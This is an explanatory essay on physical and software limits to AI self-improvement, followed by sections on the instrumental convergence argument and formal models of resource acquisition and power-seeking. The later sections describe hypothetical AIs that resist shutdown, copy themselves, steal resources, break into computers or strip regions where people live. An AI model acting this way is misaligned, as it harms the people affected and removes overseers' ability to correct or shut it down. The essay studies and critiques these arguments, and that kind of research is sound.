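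In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd traces the heat from erasing a bit to the basic laws of motion, which never merge two different states into one. The information in the erased bit must therefore go either into another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 and is now certainly 0 has lost k × ln 2 of entropy, a measure of disorder. The surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that takes k × T × ln 2 of heat.

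One objection to Landauer's principle in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) is that engineers could in theory erase information without any net increase in entropy. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, agrees that this is possible when the data are random, because erasing them only moves entropy from the bit to its surroundings, which still have to absorb it. An ordinary program also erases data that its earlier steps fully determined, and the heat from that erasure is wasted.

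Real devices use more energy than Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) measured the kind of cell used in ordinary computer memory and found that it exceeded the limit even when given effectively unlimited time to erase a bit.

### How far chips are from the limit

Forethought estimates the number of erasures per operation by considering an operation on two 8-bit numbers. The chip takes in sixteen bits and outputs eight, so it erases eight bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching the limit.

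The figure for today's chips is about right for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, which draws about a kilowatt, performs about 9 × 10^12 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the most efficient chips of 2024 performed between 1.4 × 10^12 and 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Any chip that works like today's would need more energy than Landauer's limit to store bits reliably. Heat makes electrons jostle, and the chance that this noise flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. With E at 10 kT, the chance is about 1 in 20,000 each time, which would ruin any long calculation. At 40 kT it is about 4 in 10^18. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) therefore expect reliable storage to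 take 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit. If each of Forethought's ten erasures took that much energy, there would still be room for efficiency to improve by 4.5 to 5.5 factors of ten.

Ho and colleagues also include energy uses that Forethought's conversion leaves out. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors per operation, while a practical one might switch 3,000, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. Fetching one bit from main memory now takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, which is 1.7 billion times Landauer's limit. Allowing for switching and wiring, their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100 after adjusting for precision. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

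That estimate covers only CMOS, the technology used in nearly all present chips. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research centre, give a more pessimistic estimate, putting conventional CMOS only about ten times away from its ultimate limits at the level of basic circuits. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but neither allows a millionfold gain without a new kind of hardware.

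The human brain offers another comparison. If it performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it manages 5 × 10^13 per joule, about five times Forethought's figure for chips. The Landauer limit would be 600,000 times the brain's figure. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on a web forum, argues that the brain's wiring uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy needed to send signals over its distances. If so, a machine could come close to the Landauer limit only by sending far fewer signals or sending them much shorter distances.

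If chips can improve only 200-fold, they would reach that limit in about 15 years at the historical pace of one doubling every two years. After that, the price of energy would limit how cheap computation could get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so Ho and colleagues could still treat power as a minor expense. If factories made the same chip for $300, power would make up most of the cost, and further savings in manufacturing would hardly reduce the total.

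### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always determines its input. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses information.

Any computation can be done without such losses. A gate with three inputs can pass the first two through unchanged and flip the third only when both of the others are 1. If the third input is set to 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, which the gate has preserved. However, a long calculation built this way fills the memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Bennett showed that this can be solved by running the program forwards, copying the answer, and then running the program backwards until the memory holding those results is blank again. This approach, called reversible computing,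 can in principle bring the energy used per step arbitrarily close to zero.

Some critics think every real operation, reversible or not, must dissipate at least Landauer's minimum. Bennett answers with detailed designs for machines that would dissipate less, and with the example of living cells, which in practice copy DNA into RNA nearly reversibly.

The savings require more time and memory. Bennett notes that for machines driven by an external clock, the energy lost per step is proportional to the driving force and approaches zero only as the speed does. In circuits of this kind, energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, according to *RENESIS* (2026). A chip running at a tenth of the speed would then use a tenth of the energy per operation and a hundredth of the power. An operator with a fixed power supply could run 100 such chips instead of one and do ten times the work.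 Each further tenfold increase in computation would therefore require a hundredfold increase in chips. The chips may also have to be larger, as *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts for designs converted from CMOS.

Memory also limits reversible computing. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) studies a long calculation on a machine that can store only a few checkpoints, which are complete copies of its state at some step. With eight checkpoints, the machine can complete at most 128 steps and clean up its intermediate results without erasing anything. One more checkpoint doubles the number of steps it can complete but nearly triples the number of moves. Bennett's original procedure takes 2,187 moves for the 128 steps.

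Thumann and Soloveichik prove that a very long calculation uses the least energy when the machine repeats a reversible block and erases once at the end of each. If the machine can hold four checkpoints and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible move, the best block advances four steps with nine moves and one erasure, which together use as much energy as 17 reversible moves. Erasing after every step would use as much as 36. If an erasure used less energy than a reversible move, the machine should erase everything.

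Reversible computing could therefore raise Forethought's figure for chips, but the gain depends on having many chips and a lot of memory, both of which are already harder to get than electricity.

### The software estimate

The estimate of 12 factors of ten for software starts from a comparison with people. Forethought assumes that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, or 10^15 a second for about 32 years. It puts the training of GPT-6 at 10^29 operations, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which gives five of the 12 factors of ten.

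Forethought adds between four and ten more for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they study is poor material, and evolution did not select for the best possible learner. The midpoint of the resulting range is 12, although the summary of a companion report gives 13.

Every step of this is open to doubt. GPT-6 did not exist when Forethought published the note in March 2025, so the note had to assume the size of its training run. Had it assumed 10^27 operations, the gap to the brain would have been three factors of ten and the whole range 7 to 13. Nobody knows the brain's computing rate to within a factor of ten either. The 10^24 operations also leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with. The comparison suggests that very efficient learning is possible once someone finds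 the right starting design. It doesn't show how hard that design is to find, and research may run into diminishing returns long before the ceiling.

The additional four to ten factors have no comparable basis, because nobody has seen a learner much better than a human. They make up more than half of the software estimate.

### Sunlight and waste heat

To estimate how far chip production could grow, Forethought starts with AI's share of the world's electricity use, which it puts at 0.1% to 0.3% and estimates could grow 100-fold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000-fold growth, which it rounds down to 100,000-fold.

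A 3,000-fold increase would raise the world's average electricity supply from 3.3 terawatts to about 9,800. Sunlight at ground level averages roughly 185 watts per square metre over day, night and all latitudes. Solar panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover about 40% of the Earth's surface, which is more than all of its land. A 3,000-fold increase is therefore a fair outer limit, but a civilisation that kept space for farms and forests would stop well short of it.

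Fusion or other new energy sources wouldn't remove the limit, because all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Spread over the whole planet, the full 9,800 terawatts would be 19 watts per square metre, and AI's share of 1,000 to 3,000 terawatts would be 2 to 6. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4. Solar panels on the ground cause much less of this warming, since most of the sunlight they catch would have heated the ground anyway. Energy from reactors, or from power stations in orbit that beam it down, would all be extra heat.

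Far more solar power is available in space than on Earth. A sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so at 1,360 watts per square metre the Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of this, which accounts for Forethought's extra nine factors of ten. Capturing the Sun's entire output at that distance with panels weighing one kilogram per square metre would take nearly four times the mass of the Moon. Panels nearer the Sun would need less material but would have to withstand more heat.

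### Cooling and distance

Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a computer could erase more bits per joule in colder surroundings. Refrigerating the computer doesn't have the same effect. To move heat from a chip at 30 kelvins into a room at 300, even a perfect refrigerator has to release ten times that heat into the room, which cancels the saving.

A computer in deep space has cold surroundings, but cold objects radiate heat slowly. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator at 30 kelvins gives off 10,000 times less heat per square metre than one at 300. Erasing a bit at 30 kelvins would produce a tenth as much heat, but the computer would still need 1,000 times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

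The speed of light sets another limit. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, as Ho and colleagues point out, so spreading a chip out to save energy on its wiring makes it harder to coordinate. A signal would take at least 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit. Such a machine could run vast numbers of separate minds, but a single mind spread across it, whose parts all had to agree at each step, could finish only a few dozen steps of thought a day. Adding hardware would therefore increase the number of minds much more easily than the speed of any one of them.

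### Lloyd's absolute bounds

Lloyd asked what the laws of physics allow if one ignores every question of engineering. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit depends on its energy:

maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ (π × ħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the energy the computer contains rather than the energy it consumes. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs more slowly.

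Physics also limits memory, because a system can store only as much information as its number of distinguishable states allows. Lloyd calculates a limit of about 10^31 bits for a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre.

This "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all its matter into energy, and he compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors would also produce heat. Even with fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, energy would have to flow through it at 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives lower bounds than these, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

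Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations a second. Reading the memory of such a machine through a single fast connection would take thousands of years. These bounds are too remote to be useful for forecasting, but they show that energy supply and heat would stop a growing AI long before quantum mechanics did.

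### Why a distant ceiling need not mean equally large gains in ability

Each step in AI ability has needed many times more compute than the last. Forethought estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about 1,000 times as much effective compute. At that rate, the 12 factors of ten from software would bring four such jumps, better chips about two, and more chips between two and five. A total increase of 10^32 in effective compute would bring only about 11 jumps.

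Eleven jumps could still add up to an enormous gain in ability. Two jumps separate GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, from GPT-4. The estimate assumes that the recent relationship between compute and ability will hold over a range that no one has tested, so the actual gain could be larger or smaller.

There is no natural unit for measuring a "jump" either. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate when measured in Elo, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

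Some abilities may stop improving well before compute runs out. Ord observes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Unlimited compute might help little with work that nobody has a clear way to score. Training data may also lack what a system needs to learn some skills.

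### Why growth could not become infinite

An improvement to an AI must go through a round of research, training and testing before it helps to produce another. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it. The models of self-improvement that end in a singularity usually leave out this delay and treat feedback as continuous, so that every small gain in ability immediately speeds up the next.

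Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. With continuous feedback, it becomes infinite after one year. If gains are instead added only at the end of each year, ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but ability remains finite at every date.

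Ord's theorem gives the general condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ability becomes infinite by some finite date if, and only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If they take finite time in total, infinitely many fit before some date, and even small gains can add up to infinity. Even very large gains per round therefore can't produce a singularity unless the rounds get shorter fast enough. If every round must take at least some minimum time, whether a month or a second, a singularity is impossible.

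### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a minimum

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early example, which Ord retells. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

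By the end of year four, computers would be infinitely fast. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 years | 32 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
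| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 10 years | – | About 540 million |

The two cases are identical for the first 3.75 years, so nobody watching the early doublings could tell which one they were in. After that, the case with a minimum grows exponentially, 16-fold a year.

A minimum doubling time also delays the point at which growth would reach a physical ceiling. A millionfold increase, about Forethought's limit for chip technology, takes 20 doublings. Without a minimum, the twentieth doubling would take two minutes and finish two minutes before the end of year four. It would finish after just over five years with a one-month minimum, 7.75 years with the three-month minimum, and 21 years with a one-year minimum.

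Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, although in practice doublings have become harder. Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found some weaker speed-ups would also fit infinitely many rounds of improvement into a finite time. If round n takes 2/n² years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If it takes 2/n years, the first ten rounds take 5.9 years, the first thousand take 15, and the total grows without limit.

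Forethought estimates that effective compute for AI was already growing about tenfold a year by early 2025. A self-improving AI limited to one doubling every three months would grow sixteen-fold a year, which is not much faster than recent progress. Much faster growth would require larger gains in each round. If, after reaching the three-month minimum, successive rounds multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability would rise 1,024-fold in the first year and, if the pattern continued, about 70 billion-fold in two. That growth would still be faster than exponential, but it would not produce a singularity.

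### How short a round could be

Ord lists rounds of self-improvement that last from seconds to decades. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips could take decades. The shortest rounds also offer the least improvement, since an agent that keeps rewriting its own tools without changing the underlying model will probably run out of useful changes quickly. Faster chips and better algorithms may shorten a training run, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of any kind of round could get arbitrarily close to zero.

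Forethought estimates that if everything went as well as physics seems to allow, effective compute might double about every day, 100 times the recent pace. For software, it notes that developers could test some improvements to a finished model within a day. For hardware, it points to fruit flies, which grow from egg to adult in a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population's total brainpower can double about once a day.

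The fruit fly example is weaker evidence for such fast growth than it seems. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, as Forethought acknowledges, and flies multiply that fast only while someone supplies ripe fruit. A chip factory that doubled daily would need its supplies of silicon, metals and electricity to double daily too. Forethought treats this rate as a theoretical limit, not a prediction.

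The choice of speed makes an enormous difference to when growth would reach each of Forethought's ceilings.

| Ceiling | At tenfold a year | At one doubling every three months | At one doubling a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (12 factors of ten) | 12 years | 10 years | 40 days |
| Software and better chips (18) | 18 years | 15 years | 60 days |
| All three, with energy from Earth (23) | 23 years | 19 years | 76 days |
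| All three, with all of the Sun's energy (32) | 32 years | 27 years | 106 days |

The bottom right figure must be wrong, because moving several Moons' worth of material around the solar system would take far longer than 106 days. The software figures are harder to rule out, and they show why the length of a round matters more than the ceiling over the next decade or two. Even the lowest ceiling in the table would allow ten years of growth at the speeds observed so far.

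Growth beyond the Sun's resources could not stay exponential forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so an expanding civilisation can reach at most a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light, and the resources inside it grow with the cube of the radius. Doubling the volume takes a 26% larger radius, so a civilisation that had expanded at the speed of light for 1,000 years would need another 260 years for its next doubling, and each doubling after that would take longer.

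### What the approach to a limit would look like

Ord expects growth to pass through several phases. While humans do the research, ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds are as short as they can get, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It then levels off near whichever ceiling comes first. Ord assumes here that each round multiplies ability by a constant factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once rounds reached their minimum length.

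The phases would be hard to tell apart while they were happening. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't show that a singularity was coming. Some measures can even reach infinity without unlimited improvement. If an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%.

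Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. He also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics, because even a one-time tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade's worth of progress each year.

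## The argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources

Chips, power, heat and time limit the resources a self-improving AI could get. Whether it would try to get more than its owners gave it depends on its goals, but a well-known argument concludes that almost any goal would give it a reason to try. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made this argument for advanced AI systems of any design, and Bostrom extended it to intelligent agents in general in 2012.

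More of the four basic resources (space, time, matter and free energy) helps with almost any goal. Omohundro's example is a robot that wants only to play good chess. Omohundro (2009) predicted in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, that without careful design such a robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The robot would have no reason to care whom it hurt to get them, because its goal concerns only chess. Omohundro later added that it could use more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors, which would give it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

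Omohundro calls such a tendency a drive, which he defines as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom argues that some things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence and discusses five such things: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources.

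### The argument step by step

Combining the two papers gives the following argument about resources:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI acts in whatever way it expects will best achieve its final goal.
2. For almost any final goal, an agent with more space, time, matter and free energy can achieve the goal more fully or more reliably.
3. In many situations, the AI can get more of these resources at a cost lower than their value to it.
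4. The AI is intelligent enough to notice this.
5. Nothing in its final goal counts heavily enough against getting them.
6. Therefore, in many situations, an AI with almost any final goal will try to acquire more resources.

Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to argue that an advanced AI would pursue its goal consistently. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each outcome a number for how much it wants it, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. According to the theorem, others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay $10 for each move to a city she prefers, she will spend $30 to end up where she started. He expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses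 in itself and remove even those that no rival has yet exploited.

Bostrom is less sure about that. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. But the argument about resources doesn't depend on perfect consistency, because even a person with a few circular preferences has good reasons to want money.

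It is easier to accept that resources are useful for very different goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, compares making diamonds with making paperclips. The products may have almost nothing in common, but making either takes energy, and the best way to transport that energy is likely to be similar. For the same reason, people who found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables could tell that an advanced civilisation had built it, even if they didn't know what it was for.

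Both writers say "almost" because some goals are exceptions. An AI whose goal was to use as little energy as possible, or to switch itself off at once, would have little reason to acquire a power station.

An AI could be intelligent and still have a goal that gave it no reason to avoid taking resources from others. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Concern for people would therefore have to come from the AI's designers or its training.

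Some critics reply that nobody can predict what a system much more intelligent than humans would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, answer with a comparison to chess. A weak player can't predict a very strong program's next move, but can confidently predict that the program will win. Similarly, one might predict that an AI would gather resources, but not how.

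### How much would be enough

People usually want more than they need to survive, often for social reasons such as status, friends and influence. Bostrom argues that an AI without these social motives could still have reason to acquire more than the hardware it needs to run its mind. It could use the extra resources for backup copies and defences, or to create more of whatever it valued, and these projects could take more than one planet's worth of material.

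Omohundro also expects resources to become easier to acquire. If an AI could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself from the material it found, it would need to launch only one, and even resources of little value would then be worth collecting. He adds that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and prevent others from taking them.

An impatient agent might go on acquiring resources forever, but only those that paid off quickly. Suppose it discounts the future at 1% a year. A spacecraft launched 1,000 years from now would then seem about 21,000 times less valuable than one launched today, but its cost would also seem about 21,000 times smaller. As Bostrom points out, the later launch is worthwhile if the earlier one is. A delay between the cost and the return matters more. If the spacecraft took 500 years to bring anything back, the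 return would have to be about 145 times the cost to justify the launch.

Bostrom himself limits the argument. Agents without easy ways to get resources, or to turn raw material into something useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. An agent that arrives late may find others have already taken everything within reach. When several agents of similar power compete, he says, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. Present AI systems are closer to these cases than to the lone superintelligence for which his argument is strongest.

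### Why compute is a special case

Compute can serve an agent's goal directly, for example if the goal is to calculate digits of pi. Unlike steel, which an agent can turn into paperclips without changing itself, compute can also run the agent faster, for longer or in more copies. The agent can then find better ways to use its other resources, including to get more compute.

Even an agent with a purely intellectual goal might therefore want physical resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, about a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine might use up the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to build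 computers that worked out better ways of running the planet.

Compute differs from other inputs in that an agent with more of everything else has more reason to want it, while an agent with little may have no reason to want it at all. Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy and makes one paperclip per unit. It can use 2 units on extra computation to find a method that makes 1.5 paperclips per unit. The remaining 8 units then make 12 paperclips instead of 10. With 100 units of energy, the same computation would raise the total from 100 to 147, but with only 4 units, it would lower the total from 4 to 3. The agent breaks even at 6 units.

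Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an agent that gains by having less intelligence. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has little left to work out, so it digests part of its own brain. An AI with a simple task, or with reliable advice from someone else, might also lose more than it gained by thinking more.

Unlike extra steel, extra compute would also speed up a self-improving AI's research on its successor, which carries a risk. Omohundro points out that a small mistake during self-modification could change the system's goal and make all its later behaviour bad by its present standards. Giving such a successor more compute would set back the original AI's goal. An AI that reasoned this way would want to understand its own goal precisely before it used new hardware to redesign itself, and it might delay the redesign if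 it could not.

### A model of regions and resources

Until 2016 the argument was made almost entirely in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, then built a mathematical model to find the conditions under which the argument holds.

Their universe consists of separate regions, such as a factory, a desert or a planet, each in some state. At each step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and the region's next state depends on its current state and that action.

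The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. Some actions require certain resources, but the agent can always do nothing. An action may use up the resources sent to a region, return them or add new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count technology as a resource. A furnace, for example, would allow the agent to exchange ore for steel. They can represent space travel by making a region unreachable until the agent has used the resources the journey requires.

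The agent gives a score to the final state of each region and adds the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent picks a strategy with the highest total value among those its resources allow.

An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region, whether forest or car park, adds the same amount to the agent's total score. Its only reason to act there is therefore to get resources for use elsewhere.

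A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it borrows and at some point adds something new. If it needs no borrowed resources, it is a "free lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they generate enough energy to replace what was used to make them. The formal definition is stricter than this example because it requires every action to return what it used. A panel that takes a year to replace its energy meets the definition only if one step of the model lasts at least a year. The model therefore leaves out the period in which an agent has spent resources on a power station but cannot yet use it.

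### What the model proves

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where a cheap lunch is available, and the lunch uses nothing the agent needs elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove that at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources from that region. The proof starts with a best strategy that leaves the region alone and adds the cheap lunch to it. The agent's total score stays the same, because everything elsewhere can go on as before and the agent doesn't care what happens in the region.

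This result is weak because it establishes only a tie, so the agent might just as well leave the region alone. For a free lunch, though, the tie exists whatever the agent values in other regions.

Let u be the best score the agent can get from all other regions without any resources from this one. Their main theorem shows that if the resources from a cheap lunch here would let the agent score more than u in those other regions, every best strategy takes resources from this region.

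Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the scores it gives to the region's best and worst states. If the resources would let it score more than u + Δ elsewhere, every best strategy still involves taking them. The agent's concern for the region therefore protects it only if that concern outweighs what the agent could gain elsewhere.

The proofs are short, and the pair accept that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful mainly because they make the conditions explicit, so anyone who thinks a powerful AI would leave a region alone has to say which condition fails.

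### A worked case

An agent has 10 units of energy and makes one paperclip per unit. People live in a nearby region that the agent could use for energy. Using the region would take 2 units and yield 6, so the agent would make 14 paperclips instead of 10. If the agent doesn't care about the region, it will use it.

Now suppose the agent values leaving the region alone as much as 5 paperclips. Leaving it alone is then worth 15 and using it is worth 14, so the agent leaves it alone. If the yield rises to 8, using the region is worth 16, so the agent uses it.

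| Energy the region yields | Value of leaving it alone | Total if the agent leaves it | Total if the agent uses it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 14 | Use it |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | 14 | Leave it |
| 8 | 5 | 15 | 16 | Use it |

In the terms of the theorem, u is 10 and Δ is 5. More generally, the agent uses the region whenever:

yield − cost > value of leaving the region alone

The residents' safety depends on technology as well as on the agent's values. If the yield stays at 6 but a better machine consumes half a unit of resources instead of 2, using the region is worth 15.5 and the agent takes it, even though it values the region as much as before. A system that behaved well while resources were hard to extract could therefore behave differently once it had better tools.

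Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more elaborate example, the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any bit, which destroys the bit and gives the agent one unit of energy. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent cares about a region that reads 0000 and is indifferent to another that reads 0110. Using only the first region, it can burn two bits and change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits of the second region instead, it can change all four in the first and score 4.

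Caring about the second region might not help the people who live there. An agent that wanted 1s in that region too would change or burn the region's 0s, leaving at most one 0. If the residents liked the pattern 0110, they would lose it either way. To help them, the agent's values have to match what they want.

### Why most reward functions favour open options

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of theorem, which compares large numbers of possible goals. Thorstad (2026) sets out a simplified version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent gains by being there. The agent chooses its moves to collect the most reward over time, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

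Suppose the agent can either shut down permanently, which is a single state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so a patient agent would enter the room in those four. If the room had 99 states and each of the 100 states had a different reward, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1% of the possible assignments.

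Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the possible futures after one choice include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the futures after another choice, and the agent can't reach either set of futures in any other way. Then at least as many ways of swapping rewards among states favour the choice with more options as favour the other. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so most reward functions also favour avoiding it.

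They also give a definition of power:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from that state − reward for the state itself)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. In the three-state example, with every order equally likely, shutdown has a power of 2, the average reward. For a very patient agent, the room has a power of about 2.67, because the agent can choose the better of two states.

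The theorem is about the number of futures an agent can reach, and it has no term for energy or matter. More energy gives an agent more power in this sense only if it lets the agent reach more futures. An agent locked in a vault with a ton of uranium it cannot use has no more options than one locked in an empty vault.

Keeping options open can conflict with using resources. Burning a barrel of oil gives an agent energy now but rules out every future in which it still has the oil. In the Bit Universe, the best strategy destroys bits permanently, so the agent ends with fewer options than it started with. The two results therefore support different parts of Bostrom's thesis. Turner and colleagues show why avoiding shutdown would serve many goals, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when an agent would strip a region of its resources.

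Turner and colleagues connect their theorem to resources only as a conjecture. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they suggest that very patient agents would tend to "seek power by accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents". That could be true in a world where resources make many futures possible and there aren't enough for everyone, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about how any particular agent will behave by counting reward functions.

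### What the models assume

Both models describe an agent that always finds the best possible strategy. No real system can do that in a complicated world, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say this assumption comes close to assuming the agent knows everything. They argue that a powerful system that only approximated this behaviour would still be very likely to strip a region of resources if it could work out how. But their model can't show when a limited system would work that out, or whether it would settle for an easier plan first. Turner and colleagues' theorem also concerns the best choice under each reward function, so it doesn't predict what a partly trained system will do.

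The theorems about regions also require acquisition to return at least as much as it uses. This condition is easier to meet in the model than in practice, because the model's agent acts in every region at once and one task never distracts it from another. Suppose the paperclip agent had to neglect its factory while it exploited the new region, and lost 5 paperclips as a result. It would end up with 9 instead of 14 and would do better to leave the new region alone.

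Regions in the model are independent, so what happens in one affects the others only through the agent's pool of resources. Real regions can affect each other directly. For example, an agent that cut down a forest it didn't care about might flood a valley it valued. The agent in the model also adds up a separate score for each region, so it can't value a relationship between regions, such as a fair division of water between two towns.

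In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent is outside the universe it acts on, and nothing that happens in a region can damage it or make it more intelligent. This is a serious gap in a model meant to capture Omohundro's argument, since compute matters largely because it makes the agent more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround in which the agent can act only once every hundred steps until it acquires certain resources, but they call such solutions ad hoc.

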